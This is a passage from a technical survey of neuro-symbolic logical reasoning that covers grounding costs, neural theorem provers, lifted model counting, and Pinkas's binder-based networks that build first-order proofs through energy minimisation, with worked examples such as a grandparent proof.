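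Lazy grounding, which creates a copy only when the search reaches it, handled about 2,100 things with the help of hand-written search hints. A program called newground shifts work from grounding to solving, but it handled only 50. ProASP replaces some ground constraints with compiled code and used relatively little memory, but it ran out of time beyond 350.

Semmelrock and Friedrich did best by combining two ideas. They solved the problem in batches of five people, treating earlier placements as fixed, and added conditions that stop the program from generating choices that a constraint already forbids. For instance, if a frame is full with one module, the program no longer creates a proposition for putting a second module there. With both ideas they reached 6,200 things, still well short of 30,000. At 2,100 things, the extra conditions cut the size of the grounding by 99.6% compared with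 batches alone. But the method relies on never having to undo an earlier placement, and many other tasks don't allow that.

### Matching symbols by similarity

Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel's neural theorem prover of 2017 keeps variables in its rules and fills them in as a proof proceeds. *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a network trained to perform unification within a process like backward chaining. The prover works backwards from the query and keeps a substitution, the variable values found so far, so it never needs to list all ground clauses.

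The neural prover uses a softer form of unification than Robinson's. If a query asks for a grandmother and the only relevant rule concludes "grandma", ordinary unification fails because the symbols differ. The neural prover instead gives every predicate and constant a vector and scores a match by how close the two vectors are. A variable takes the value it is matched with. A proof's score is that of its weakest match, and the answer to the query takes the score of the best proof. Training on known facts moves the vectors of symbols used in similar ways closer together. The prover can also learn a rule by starting from a template whose predicates are vectors that don't yet belong to any symbol.

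With soft matching, the goal Parent(Carol, y) matches every fact in the knowledge base to some degree, whereas ordinary backward chaining would match it only to the recorded facts about Carol's children. A rule with two conditions therefore produces about K² partial proofs from K facts, or about 96 billion for the 310,079 facts in FB15k-237. The count grows exponentially with the depth of the proof. Rocktäschel and Riedel kept only the best partial matches, and Pasquale Minervini and colleagues later used fast nearest-neighbour search to find promising facts without scoring all of them. Either shortcut can discard a match that would have led to the best proof.

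The neural prover enumerates matches instead of terms. It also needs a depth limit, and its language has no functions, so it can't build terms like mother(mother(Anne)).

### Counting interchangeable objects together

Lifted inference treats objects as interchangeable when nothing distinguishes them. If a program has no facts specific to Anne or Bob, it can work with the number of people who smoke without tracking which ones do.

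Tóth, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains*, use the rule that a smoker's friends smoke:

Smokes(x) and Friends(x, y) imply Smokes(y)

Suppose s people out of c smoke. The rule forbids a friendship from a smoker to a non-smoker, which excludes s(c − s) of the c² possible friendships. The others can be true or false. The number of models is therefore the sum, for s from 0 to c, of:

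(c choose s) × 2^(c² − s(c − s))

For three people, the sum is 512 + 384 + 384 + 512 = 1,792, out of 4,096 truth assignments. For 1,000 people, the sum has 1,001 terms, while there are 2^1,001,000 truth assignments. Weighting each model turns the count into probabilities, so the same approach works for Markov logic networks.

Lifting addresses the difficulty of counting a ground formula's models, which selective grounding does not remove. Sun, Klipfel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* that this counting is hard even when a program can write out the formula.

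If no sentence uses more than two variables, lifted counting always takes polynomial time in the number of objects. With three variables, there is no such general method unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, though some three-variable rules are still easy. The grandparent rule and the friends-of-friends rule both have three variables. Ordering people by age also normally takes three, to state that if x is older than y and y is older than z, then x is older than z. Tóth and colleagues built one such ordering into the language and proved that counting remains polynomial. With two independent orderings, such as age and height, counting becomes hard again.

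Polynomial-time algorithms can also be slow. Sun and colleagues proved an upper bound on their algorithm's running time that grows as c¹² for counting the networks in which everyone has exactly five friends. Two earlier lifted methods reached at most 35 and 44 people on this problem. The new algorithm handled substantially more, but these are still small populations.

Known facts are a bigger obstacle for data like FB15k-237, because each fact about a named person makes that person less interchangeable with the others. If everyone has a different list of recorded friends, there may be no groups of interchangeable people left to count.

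*Lifted Relational Probabilistic Inference via Implicit Learning* (Ge, Juba and colleagues, 2026) extends lifting to cases where nobody has a complete model. It combines incomplete general rules with partly hidden observations. In its example, a laboratory gives drugs to mice, and in 20% of cases the scans don't show whether a tumour shrank. A rule says that a drug can advance to the next stage only if it shrinks more than 80% of tumours. The algorithm can refute the claim that every drug advances, and it doesn't have to learn a full probability model of drugs and tumours first.

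It does this by looking for an algebraic contradiction among expected values, such as the average number of tumours shrunk by a drug. When two expected values differ only in the names of interchangeable individuals, they share one variable. The algorithm also enforces the constraints from all the observations together. It still does a little grounding, substituting the constants mentioned in the rules plus as many spare names as a rule has variables. With one constant and a three-variable rule, that makes 4 names and 64 ground copies, even if the universe is infinite. Ge, Juba and Kris Nilsson had proved in 2025 that these copies are enough to find any contradiction of a given algebraic degree that exists in the infinite case.

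The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the input size when the degree and the number of variables are fixed. But the algorithm can miss contradictions of higher degree, and many constants would enlarge the grounding. Ge and colleagues ran no experiments, so how well it works on large databases is unknown. The algorithm solves an optimisation problem and contains no neural network.

### Packing every truth value into one number

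The core method, which Steffen Hölldobler, Yvonne Kalinke and Hans-Peter Störr extended to first-order programs in 1999, encodes an interpretation, meaning a truth value for every atom in the infinite Herbrand base, as one real number. It lists the ground atoms in some order and writes each atom's truth value as a digit of that number.

Robinson's arithmetic example, with its two clauses about 0 and its successors, shows how this works. The first atom in the list states that 0 is a number, the next that 1 is, and so on. In base 4, the digit at position p is 1 if atom p is true and 0 if it is false, so a true atom at position p adds 4^(−p) to the total. (Base 2 would be ambiguous, because 0.1000… and 0.0111… are the same number.)

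The network has to compute the consequence operator, which takes a set of true atoms and returns everything that the rules derive from them in one step. In this example, the first atom always becomes true, and every true atom makes its successor true. If r is the code of the current interpretation, the code of the next is:

1/4 + r/4

The value starts at 0, meaning no atom is true, and repeated steps take it to 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328125 and so on towards 1/3. In base 4, 1/3 is 0.1111…, which means every atom is true. A single unit with a feedback connection therefore converges to the truth values of infinitely many atoms, whereas Robinson's resolution steps went on forever.

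Most programs don't give such a simple function. Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr proved that the function is continuous for a suitable class of programs, so by a standard theorem a network with one hidden layer can approximate it as closely as anyone wants. A network builder that Sebastian Bader and colleagues published in 2007 requires every variable in a rule's conditions to also appear in its conclusion. The grandparent rule doesn't meet this requirement because y occurs only in the conditions. With the function "mother" in the language, one GrandParent atom could depend on infinitely many possible values of y.

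Precision is the more practical limit. Each atom takes up two binary digits, so a standard 64-bit floating-point number has room for about 27 atoms. The family of three, with its 18 atoms for Parent and GrandParent, fits into one number, but adding a fourth person raises the count to 32, which does not fit. The network's approximation error must also be less than a third of 4^(−p) to read atom p correctly, which for the tenth atom is about one part in three million. The method gives every ground atom a place in the list, but a real network can recover only the earliest ones. Bader and colleagues spread the atoms over several numbers, which makes room for more of them but requires more units as the list grows.

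## How can a pool of binders represent terms and formulas?

The core method gives every ground atom a place before the network starts, even if that place is only a digit. With binders, the network instead has a stock of blank parts and uses them to assemble the few expressions that the current problem needs. Pinkas's proof-building network of 1991 already had such parts, called "instances". Pinkas, Priscila Lima and Shimon Cohen later developed the idea in a progress report, *Compact Crossbar Variable Binding for Neuro-Symbolic Computation* (2011), then in *A Dynamic Binding Mechanism for Retrieving and Unifying Complex Predicate-Logic Knowledge* (2012) and a third paper in 2013.

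### The plain crossbar

A crossbar is a matrix of units in which an active unit at row i, column j means that i is bound to j. *Artificial Neural Networks that Learn to Satisfy Logic Constraints* (Pinkas and Cohen, 2017) illustrates this with toy blocks. One crossbar has a row for each of five objects and a column for each of three colours. Another has the same rows and a column for each of three sizes. If the third row has its "green" unit active in the first crossbar and its "small" unit active in the second, the third object is a small green block. A crossbar can also represent a relation, such as which object sits directly on which. In a five-by-five crossbar for this relation, four active units out of 25 describe a scene with one block on another and three blocks on the floor.

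Nested expressions are a problem for a plain crossbar. To put mother(mother(Anne)) into the first slot of GrandParent, it needs a column for that term and for every other term that could go there. For the 2,090,918 terms that 0, 1 and "plus" generate up to depth 4, the two slots of a single predicate would take over 4 million units. One more level of nesting would take about 9 trillion. The designer also has to list all these terms in advance, so the network can't form a term the designer didn't foresee.

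Giving columns only to simple symbols doesn't help, because it brings back the confusion between mother(Anne) and mother(mother(Anne)).

### Binders as nodes of a graph

Besold and colleagues call binders indirect pointers because two things are bound exactly when some binder points to both. Each binder has one row in a symbol crossbar, which records its symbol, and one row in an arc crossbar, which records which other binders fill its slots.

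Together the two crossbars can hold any labelled directed graph that fits in the pool, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows, with a label on each node and arrow. The binders are the nodes, the symbol crossbar stores their labels, and the arc crossbar stores the arrows, each labelled with a slot number. An expression in first-order logic is such a graph, with an arrow from each predicate or function to whatever fills each of its slots.

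GrandParent(mother(mother(Anne)), Anne) takes four binders, b1 to b4. The language has four symbols, so the symbol crossbar has 4 × 4 = 16 units:

| | GrandParent | Parent | mother | Anne |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| b1 | 1 | | | |
| b2 | | | 1 | |
| b3 | | | 1 | |
| b4 | | | | 1 |

The arc crossbar has a third dimension for the slots. Parent and GrandParent have two slots each, so it has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 units. Every cell below contains two units, and the number shows which of them is on:

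| From | to b1 | to b2 | to b3 | to b4 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| b1 | | slot 1 | | slot 2 |
| b2 | | | slot 1 | |
| b3 | | | | slot 1 |
| b4 | | | | |

Binder b4 is Anne, b3 is the mother of b4, b2 is the mother of b3, and b1 relates b2 to b4. Eight of the 48 units are on. The name Anne occurs twice in the formula, but both occurrences use b4, which therefore has two incoming arrows. If the first slot of b1 pointed to b3 instead of b2, the formula would become GrandParent(mother(Anne), Anne), and no other unit would have to change.

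Two more binders deal with the pair of facts that a plain set of units for Parent, mother and Anne could not keep apart. Let b5 and b6 both point to Parent. The slots of b5 point to b2 and b3, and those of b6 point to b3 and b4:

- b5 is Parent(mother(mother(Anne)), mother(Anne))
- b6 is Parent(mother(Anne), Anne)

Anne's mother now fills the second slot of one Parent fact and the first slot of the other, and nothing suggests that she is her own parent. This also answers the objection to duplicate units, because b5 and b6 are separate binders that point to the same symbol, Parent, so knowledge about Parent can apply to both.

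Sharing also reduces the number of binders needed. These three atoms contain 15 symbols when written out separately, but they need only six binders. The reduction can be much larger. Suppose one binder carries the constant 1, a second is "plus" with both slots pointing to the first, a third is "plus" with both slots pointing to the second, and so on. After ten levels, 11 binders hold an expression that has 2,047 symbols when written out. Sharing doesn't help with a term whose parts are all different, because each part needs its own binder.

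### Variables, clauses and a whole proof

A variable with no value yet is a binder without a symbol. Its row in the symbol crossbar is blank, and other binders point to it. An unused binder also has a blank row, but nothing points to it.

The same six binders can therefore hold the general grandparent rule. Leave b2, b3 and b4 blank, and they serve as x, y and z:

- b5 is Parent(x, y)
- b6 is Parent(y, z)
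- b1 is GrandParent(x, z)

Both occurrences of the variable y are b3, so y can't take two different values. To fill in the rule for Anne, the network turns on five more units and leaves the rest unchanged. Two make b2 and b3 carry "mother", one makes b4 carry "Anne", and two add the arrows from b2 to b3 and from b3 to b4. McCarthy had criticised neural-network research for its fixation on propositions. In this network, the general rule and its application to Anne share one structure, built from the same binders.

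A clause also has to record which atoms belong to it and which of them are negated. In the 1991 network, Pinkas used a separate matrix for this, with one row for each line of the proof, one column for each binder, and two units in each cell, for a positive and a negated atom. Besold and colleagues give a five-line proof that Anne's mother's mother is her grandparent, and the six binders are enough for all of it:

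| Line | Positive atom | Negated atoms | Where the line comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b6 | | Rule 1 |
| 2 | b1 | b5, b6 | Rule 2 |
| 3 | b1 | b5 | Resolving lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | b5 | | Rule 1 again |
| 5 | b1 | | Resolving lines 3 and 4 |

The matrix has 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 units, of which eight are on. Line 3 follows because b6, which is positive in line 1 and negated in line 2, cancels.

The number of binders needed grows slowly as family lines get longer. Proving that someone is a great-grandparent, using a rule with three Parent atoms, takes eight binders, two more than the grandparent proof. Four are for the people, three for the Parent atoms and one for the conclusion. With 1,000 people, the same change raises the number of copies in full grounding from a billion to a trillion. Each new person in the database adds one column to the symbol crossbar, which is six units if there are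 six binders.

But these counts only cover writing a proof down, not finding it or storing the rules the network has to choose from.

### Fetching rules from long-term memory

One option is to keep the whole knowledge base in the activity of the network's units. Lima built a theorem prover this way in a 2000 doctoral thesis. Its user clamped every clause onto the units, holding those units at fixed values while the rest of the network searched. This needs binders for every part of every clause, including the many that play no role in the answer.

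In 2011, Pinkas and colleagues proposed leaving the knowledge base in the connection weights and fetching items as needed. Their design has a third crossbar, with a row for each binder and a column for each item in the knowledge base. An item can be a term, a negated or unnegated atom, or a clause. When the unit at row i, column j turns on, constraints stored in the weights force binder i to take on the structure of item j.

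Rule 1, Parent(mother(u), u), shows what such constraints have to require. If binder i points to rule 1, then:

1. binder i carries the symbol Parent
2. the binder in its first slot carries the symbol "mother"
3. the binder in the slot of that "mother" is also the binder in the second slot of i

The variable u is represented only by the requirement that two arrows end at the same binder, so it has no unit of its own. In the proof about Anne, b5 and b6 both point to rule 1 and meet all three conditions. The shared binder is b4, which represents Anne, for b6, and b3, which represents Anne's mother, for b5. The network thus uses the rule twice at the same time with different values, with only one copy of the rule's column in the crossbar.

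Fetching one item can make others necessary. The grandparent query can bring in rule 2, whose two Parent atoms can bring in rule 1 twice. Everything else stays in long-term memory. Pinkas and colleagues compare this with people, who know a great deal but have only a little of it in mind at any moment. They cite the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who estimated that short-term memory holds about four items. The comparison is loose, because even the grandparent proof needs six binders and a psychologist's "item" can be a whole familiar phrase.

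A constraint can require that some binder play a role without specifying which one. In an example from Pinkas and Cohen, when a robot sees a small blue block, a constraint requires at least one binder to point to both "blue" and "small", and any free binder can satisfy it. The network allocates binders as its units update to reduce the number of violated constraints, without the memory manager that a conventional program would use. In the planning network that Pinkas and Cohen built, however, each block had its own binder.

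As a result, one expression has many equally good representations. The four-node formula about Anne can be placed in a pool of 20 binders in 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280 ways, which all have the same meaning and differ only in which binder represents which node.

### Replacing rows of units with binary codes

In many rows of these crossbars, at most one unit may be active, because a binder carries one symbol, points to one item in the knowledge base, and has one filler for each slot. Such a row is called winner-takes-all. The limit is usually enforced by an inhibitory connection between every two units, so that each tends to switch the others off. A row of 15 units needs 105 such connections.

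A row with a single winner carries little information for its size. Pinkas and colleagues therefore replaced it with a binary number. Suppose a binder points to object 6 out of 15:

| Representation | Units |
|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all row | 00000 10000 00000 |
| Binary code | 0110 |

Four units have 16 possible patterns. Fifteen of them identify the objects, and 0000 can mean that the binder points to nothing, which would represent a blank variable. The inhibitory connections also become unnecessary, because four units can't represent two numbers at once.

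For the same reason, binary codes don't work where a row may have several winners. If a row had to point to both objects 6 and 1, overlaying 0110 and 0001 would give 0111, which is object 7. In the blocks example, each block rests on only one thing, so the network can store the code of whatever is underneath. It can't store the code of "the thing on the floor", because three blocks may be there. The clause matrix from 1991 has the same problem, since one line of a proof can contain several atoms. A graph that gives each atom of a clause its own numbered slot would avoid this.

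The gain is small for small examples. Over six time steps, the full crossbar for five objects that may rest on one another has 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 units, and the coded version has 5 × 3 × 6 = 90. But with a thousand possible targets, each row shrinks from 1,000 units to 10.

The compact form complicates the constraints. A constraint about object 6 refers to one unit in a plain row, but in a coded row it has to check all four, since each of them is also used in the codes of other objects. Pinkas and Cohen warn that this may require deeper networks or higher-order connections, which multiply the values of several units, and that it may bias the representation. They left the compact form out of their experiments because of its complexity.

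### How large does working memory become?

Let N be the number of binders in the pool and K the number of items in the knowledge base. Representing the whole knowledge base in activity requires a number of binders proportional to K. Each must be able to point to any other, so the number of units grows as K². With a pool, only N binders need a row of units, and the longest rows, which point to items or symbols, grow in proportion to K. This reduces the total to N·K. Binary codes shorten these rows to log K, which gives N·log K.

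The table shows the value of each published formula for 20 binders, with base-2 logarithms rounded up. The formulas give growth rates without constant factors, so only the differences in scale matter.

| Design | Growth in units | 1,000 items | 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whole knowledge base in activity | K² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Pool of binders | N·K | 20,000 | 20,000,000 |
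| Pool with binary codes | N·log K | 200 | 400 |
| The same with an occurs check | N² + N·log K | 600 | 800 |
| General graphs with coded arcs | N·log N·log K | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The occurs check makes sure that no term contains itself. An arc crossbar can hold such a term, for instance when a binder that carries "mother" has itself in its slot. Loops can also run through several binders, so a network that checks for them has to record which binders lie beneath which others, at any depth. One binder can lie beneath many others and have many beneath it, so binary codes can't shrink this record, which takes N² units. The 2011 report gives the total as N² + log K. This is probably a slip, since each of the N binders needs its own code of log K units, and the table uses the corrected form. In 1991 Pinkas counted no extra units for the check, arguing that the matrix for slots could represent only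 finite trees.

The figure in the last row, N·log N·log K, comes from Pinkas and Cohen's description of the 2013 mechanism, which can represent any labelled directed graph. They don't derive it. If the number of slots is fixed, the crossbars need about N·log N units for coded arrows and N·log K for coded pointers to symbols and knowledge-base items. The sum is smaller than N·log N·log K for all but tiny networks, so the published figure is a loose upper bound.

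Uncoded arrows take N² units per slot. With 20 binders and two slots, that is 800 units, four times the 200 in the third row of the table. So the figure N·log K is correct for the whole working memory only if the arrows also have binary codes or N is very small compared with log K.

The varying meanings of N and K add to the confusion. In the 2011 report, N is the largest number of nodes in a solution to a unification problem. In 2012, Pinkas and colleagues use N for the size of the structures fetched from memory and give the size of the network as N·K. Besold and colleagues report N·log K and describe N as the length of the proof. "Length" must cover all the parts of the proof, not just the number of lines, since the five-line proof about Anne already takes six binders. Within a few paragraphs, Pinkas and Cohen use K for a number of colours, the number of steps in a plan and the length of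 the knowledge base.

The 1991 network is harder to compare because it was built around whole proofs. With L for the maximum proof length and S for the number of predicates, functions and constants, its size grows as:

L³ + L·K + L·S

For propositional logic the first term is only L². The first-order version adds the three-dimensional matrix for slots. The L·K term arises because each line of the proof may come from any clause in the knowledge base, and the third crossbar does the same job for binders. The later figure of N·log K covers only unification, which Pinkas and colleagues chose because it was easier to explain than full inference.

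These figures exclude long-term memory. Every binder must be able to take on the structure of every item, and each possibility needs its own constraints. According to the 2011 report, unification takes on the order of K³ constraints when the whole knowledge base of K items is active, and N²·K with a pool of N binders. For 20 binders and 1,000 items, the pool reduces the number from a billion to 400,000. The total still grows in proportion to the knowledge base, and only the active part of the network grows with its logarithm.

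In their 2011 report, Pinkas and colleagues mention initial experiments with a pool of binders and plain rows. The experiments covered rather complex unification tasks, including several simultaneous unifications and a recursive occurs check, and the researchers took the results as a sign that the approach was feasible. The report gives no success rates or running times, and tests of the binary codes were still under way.

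### What happens when units fail

Pinkas argued from the start that these networks should survive damage. *Constructing Proofs in Symmetric Networks* states that a faulty unit can't take on a role in the proof, so the network allocates other units. Pinkas (1991), in the longer technical report *First-Order Logic Proofs using Connectionist Constraints Relaxation*, attributes this fault tolerance to the many units that compete for each symbolic role. Pinkas (1993) included the property in the title of another report, *A Fault Tolerant Connectionist Architecture for Construction of Logic Proofs*.

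The 2011 report describes the effects of possible faults. If the unit that lets binder b2 point to "mother" stops firing, b2 can still point to any other symbol, and another binder can point to "mother". If the same unit is stuck on, b2 always points to "mother" and is useful only in problems that involve mothers. More damage may make b2 useless, which leaves the pool with one binder fewer. The network first loses the ability to build its largest structures, but it can still represent simpler terms. Pinkas and colleagues suggest that this might be relevant to certain language disorders in which people lose the deeper levels of sentence structure.

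According to Besold and colleagues, the redundancy is in the connections. Each binder that might need a rule has its own copy of that rule's constraints, so damage to one copy leaves the others intact. This redundancy is a benefit of having N²·K constraints.

The argument is plausible for a pool with spare binders and plain rows. It is weaker for a query that the user has clamped onto particular units, because those units have fixed roles and other units can't replace them. It also assumes that the network still finds a good solution with fewer binders available, which depends on the search and can't be determined from the representation.

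Binary codes make the binders more fragile. In a plain row for 15 objects, a dead unit stops the binder from pointing to one object. In a four-unit code, it stops the binder from pointing to the eight objects whose codes have a 1 in that position. The binder can still point to the other seven, and other binders can take over, but each failure removes more of the pool's spare capacity than it would with plain rows.

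In 2011 Pinkas and colleagues listed experiments on fault tolerance as ongoing work. The abstract of their 2012 paper states that no fatal failures occur when random units fail. The 2017 survey repeats the reasoning but gives no measurements, such as how many units can fail before the network stops finding proofs.

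## How do constraints in the weights make binders unify terms and build proofs?

The crossbars alone don't stop a binder from pointing to "mother" and "Anne" at once, or a clause from appearing in a proof with no justification. Pinkas therefore used propositional logic to write down the conditions that a correct proof must meet, and turned them into connection weights. Every violated condition raises the network's energy. The network changes its units to lower that energy, and if the energy reaches its lowest possible value, the active units represent a proof.

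### Turning clauses into energy

Take three on-off units, A, B and C, with values 1 and 0, and two constraints:

- A or B or not C, with penalty p
- not A or B, with penalty q

"A or B or not C" fails only when A and B are off and C is on. The product (1 − A)(1 − B)C equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others. "Not A or B" fails only when A is on and B is off, which A(1 − B) picks out in the same way. The energy adds up the penalties:

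E = p(1 − A)(1 − B)C + qA(1 − B)

Multiplying out gives:

E = qA + pC − qAB − pAC − pBC + pABC

Each term corresponds to a connection or a bias, whose weight is the term's coefficient with the sign reversed. The connection between A and B has weight q, while A–C and B–C each have weight p. A three-way connection among A, B and C has weight −p. The single-letter terms are biases, which are constant inputs that push a unit on or off. A has a bias of −q and C has a bias of −p.

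If only C is on, the energy is p, the penalty for the one violated constraint. If all three units are on, the energy is q + p − q − p − p + p = 0, and both constraints hold.

Now suppose A and C are on and B is off, which breaks "not A or B" and costs q. Unit B receives q from A, p from C and −p from the three-way connection, a total of q. In a Hopfield network, a unit switches on if its total input is zero or more, so B switches on and the energy falls to zero. A Boltzmann machine adds chance:

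P(unit switches on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−input/T))

T is called the temperature. The units behave almost like coin flips when T is high and almost like Hopfield units when T is low.

The signs in the energy function are easy to get wrong. For the constraints "not X or not Y or Z" and "X or Y", Besold and colleagues print the energy XYZ − 3XY + 2X + 2Y. A network that minimised this would turn X and Y off, which violates "X or Y". With penalties of 1 and 2 for violating the two constraints, the correct energy is −XYZ + 3XY − 2X − 2Y + 2.

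### Trading three-way connections for hidden units

Standard Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines connect units only in pairs. Pinkas (1991), in *Symmetric Neural Nets and Propositional Logic Satisfiability*, showed that they can still minimise higher-order energies with the help of hidden units, which stand for nothing in the original problem. In the example above, one hidden unit H is enough. It replaces pABC with:

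pAB + pH(1 − A − B + C)

When A and B are on and C is off, switching H on lowers the energy by p, which cancels the pAB term. In every other case, switching H on does not lower the energy, and the expression already equals pABC with H off. The lowest energy for each setting of A, B and C is therefore the same as before.

But each hidden unit doubles the number of states the network can be in. Pinkas and colleagues simulated the high-order connections directly. Besold and colleagues describe this as faster, with a smaller search space. *Logical Boltzmann Machines* (2021) criticises the approach because high-order networks can be complicated to construct and the added hidden units can make them inefficient to train.

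### Penalties and contradictory knowledge

Suppose one family record contains the statement that Carol is Anne's grandparent and another contains its negation. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so these two records would also prove that Anne is her own mother. *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Pinkas, 1991) introduced penalty logic, in which each assumption carries a penalty for violating it. If the statement about Carol has penalty 3 and its negation has penalty 1, accepting the statement incurs a penalty of 1 and rejecting it incurs a penalty of 3, so the network accepts it. If another record then adds the negation with penalty 4, the penalty for accepting the statement rises to 5 and the penalty for rejecting it stays at 3, so the network rejects it. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning, because new information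 can overturn an old conclusion.

Pinkas showed that any sentence of penalty logic translates into a symmetric network, and that such a sentence can describe any symmetric network. A designer can therefore specify a prover as a list of weighted logical conditions and have a program compute the network's weights. According to Besold and colleagues, a compiler built on this result has generated networks with thousands of units and tens of thousands of connections.

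### A proof written backwards

Pinkas's 1991 proof network has a fixed list of rows, each with room for one clause. The query is in row 1 and its justification is below it. If a row comes from a resolution step, its two parents are always the next two rows, so the network doesn't need units to record which rows they are. A clause needed elsewhere in the proof can be copied to another row.

Each row has an "in-proof" unit, which shows whether the row belongs to the proof, and three units marking it as original, copied or resolved. The main conditions are:

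- A row in the proof is exactly one of original, copied or resolved.
- A resolved row brings the next two rows into the proof, so they need justifications too.
- A resolved row cancels exactly one binder, which must be positive in one parent and negated in the other.
- A resolved row contains all the other atoms of its parents, with the same signs, and no more.
- A copied row contains at least the atoms of a row further down.
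- An original row has the structure of a clause in the knowledge base.

These constraints all become energy terms as described above. For instance, "if row 1 is resolved, row 2 is in the proof" fails when the "resolved" unit of row 1 is on and the "in-proof" unit of row 2 is off. With penalty r, the constraint adds r × Resolved₁ × (1 − InProof₂) to the energy, which requires one pairwise connection and a bias. The cancellation condition involves five units at once, so it needs high-order connections or hidden units.

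The words "at least" in the copying condition allow a clause to gain atoms. If A is true, then "A or B" is true, but resolution alone can't derive "A or B" from A. Copying must run in one direction, or two rows could justify each other.

To ask a question, the user clamps the query onto row 1, and a bias pushes that row's in-proof unit on. Suppose this bias lowers the energy by 1 and each violated condition raises it by 10. A valid proof then has energy −1. If no proof fits, turning the in-proof unit off violates no conditions and gives energy 0, while keeping it on violates at least one and gives energy 9 or more. At the lowest energy, row 1's in-proof unit is therefore on if and only if a proof exists within the limit.

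### Unification by sharing a binder

Two atoms can cancel only if the same binder represents both, so that binder's structure has to satisfy both clauses. The network does not run a separate unification algorithm.

In the grandparent proof, the network has to cancel the single atom of rule 1, Parent(mother(u), u), against an atom of rule 2, "not Parent(y, z)". Binder b6 represents both atoms. Rule 1 imposes the three conditions listed in the previous section, so the first slot of b6 must hold the mother of whatever fills the second. Rule 2 requires the first slot to hold the binder used for y elsewhere in the rule, and the second slot to hold the binder used for z. Together these conditions make y the mother of z. The network represents this result as a pattern of active units, whereas Robinson's procedure would record it as a substitution.

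If rule 2 contained "not Parent(Anne, z)" instead, the binder in the first slot of b6 would have to carry both "mother" and "Anne". A binder may carry only one symbol, and a slot may hold only one binder, so the network cannot satisfy every condition.

Unifying Parent(w, w) with Parent(mother(u), u) is harder because it puts one binder in both slots, which creates the kind of loop that the occurs check has to exclude. Pinkas relied on the nesting matrix, which records which binder fills which slot, to rule out loops, but the "one symbol" and "one filler" conditions don't prevent them. One way to prevent them is to let each binder point only to binders with higher numbers, so that no chain of pointers can return to its start. This adds no units, but it leaves fewer ways to place a term in the pool, and so fewer substitutes when a unit fails.

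The more flexible way uses the record, mentioned in the previous section, of which binders lie beneath which others. It takes three conditions:

1. If i fills a slot of j, then i is beneath j.
2. If i is beneath j and j is beneath k, then i is beneath k.
3. No binder is beneath itself.

For 20 binders, the condition that links i, j and k has 8,000 copies.

### The grandparent proof in 241 units

The user clamps GrandParent(V, Anne) onto row 1. Binder b1 carries GrandParent, and its second slot holds b4, which carries "Anne". The user leaves the first slot, which stands for V, for the network to fill. At the lowest energy, the six binders hold the same atoms as in the previous section. Binder b1 is the conclusion, b5 represents Anne's grandmother as a parent of Anne's mother, and b6 represents Anne's mother as a parent of Anne.

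The five steps that Besold and colleagues list then fit into the 1991 layout, in reverse order:

| Row | Clause | Justification | Binder cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b1 | Resolving rows 2 and 3 | b5 |
| 2 | b5 | Rule 1 | |
| 3 | b1 or not b5 | Resolving rows 4 and 5 | b6 |
| 4 | b6 | Rule 1 | |
| 5 | b1 or not b5 or not b6 | Rule 2 | |

Rule 2 is the only stored clause that concludes anything about grandparents, so the proof has to use it. It adds two negated Parent atoms that aren't in the query, so both have to cancel. Only Rule 1 can cancel them. Cancelling b6 makes b3 the mother of b4, who is Anne, and cancelling b5 makes b2 the mother of b3. Since b2 also fills the first slot of b1, V is mother(mother(Anne)).

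The network doesn't have to follow this logical order. Its units update without central control, so it may put together row 4 before row 1, or settle the binders before the rows.

With six binders, five rows and two stored rules, the whole apparatus comes to 241 units:

| Units | Meaning of an active unit | Total | On |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| In-proof units | This row belongs to the proof | 5 | 5 |
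| Justification units | This row is original, copied or resolved | 15 | 5 |
| Clause matrix | This binder is a positive or negated atom in this row | 60 | 8 |
| Knowledge-base matrix | This row comes from this stored clause | 10 | 3 |
| Copy matrix | This row copies that row | 25 | 0 |
| Cancellation matrix | This row's resolution cancels this binder | 30 | 2 |
| Symbol matrix | This binder carries this symbol | 24 | 6 |
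| Nesting matrix | This binder fills this slot of that binder | 72 | 8 |

The growth formula given earlier for this network, L³ + L·K + L·S, applies to its connections as well as its units. For 20 rows (L), 1,000 stored clauses (K) and 100 symbols (S), it gives 8,000 + 20,000 + 2,000 = 30,000. The propositional version has fewer units, but its connections still grow as L³, because the copying condition applies to every pair of rows and every binder. The first-order network also needs extra connections and hidden units to enforce the structure of the stored clauses, and their number is proportional to K and rises with the clauses' complexity.

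In Robinson's method, resolving the two rules gives a general result, "any parent of your mother is your grandparent", which a prover can then use for Anne, Bob and everyone else. In the network, binders are shared and each has the same value throughout the proof, so row 3 applies only to Anne, and copying it copies the same binders. The network can fetch a stored rule again with new binders, but it has to derive a new rule twice to use it for both Anne and Bob. A proof that relies heavily on intermediate results may therefore take far more rows than the written proof has lines.

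### Choosing among proofs

So far every condition has been a hard constraint, with a penalty so large that breaking it never lowers the total penalty. Soft constraints have small penalties that rank the valid proofs. Pinkas suggested using them to favour shorter or more reliable proofs and plans that cost less.

Adding a penalty of 0.01 to the energy for each row in use could make the network prefer short proofs. A five-row proof then adds 0.05, and the same proof with an unnecessary copied row adds 0.06. The penalty has to stay small. If it were 0.1 per row and the bias towards finding a proof were still 1, any proof of more than ten rows would have a higher energy than no proof, and the network would reject it.

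Another soft constraint favours the most general unifier, which fills in no more than necessary. Suppose the query is Parent(V, W), meaning "who is a parent of whom?" Rule 1 gives the answer V = mother(W), which is true for everyone. W = mother(Anne) and V = mother(mother(Anne)) is also a valid answer, but it covers only one case. Pinkas put a small penalty on each slot that a function fills. The general answer has one such slot, while the narrow one has three, because the outer "mother" fills the first slot of Parent and the inner one fills both the second slot of Parent and the slot of the outer "mother".

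The penalties can also resolve conflicts between contradictory clauses. In the longer technical report of 1991, Pinkas proposed applying penalty logic to whole arguments by accepting a query if it has a proof and its negation has no proof at least as good.

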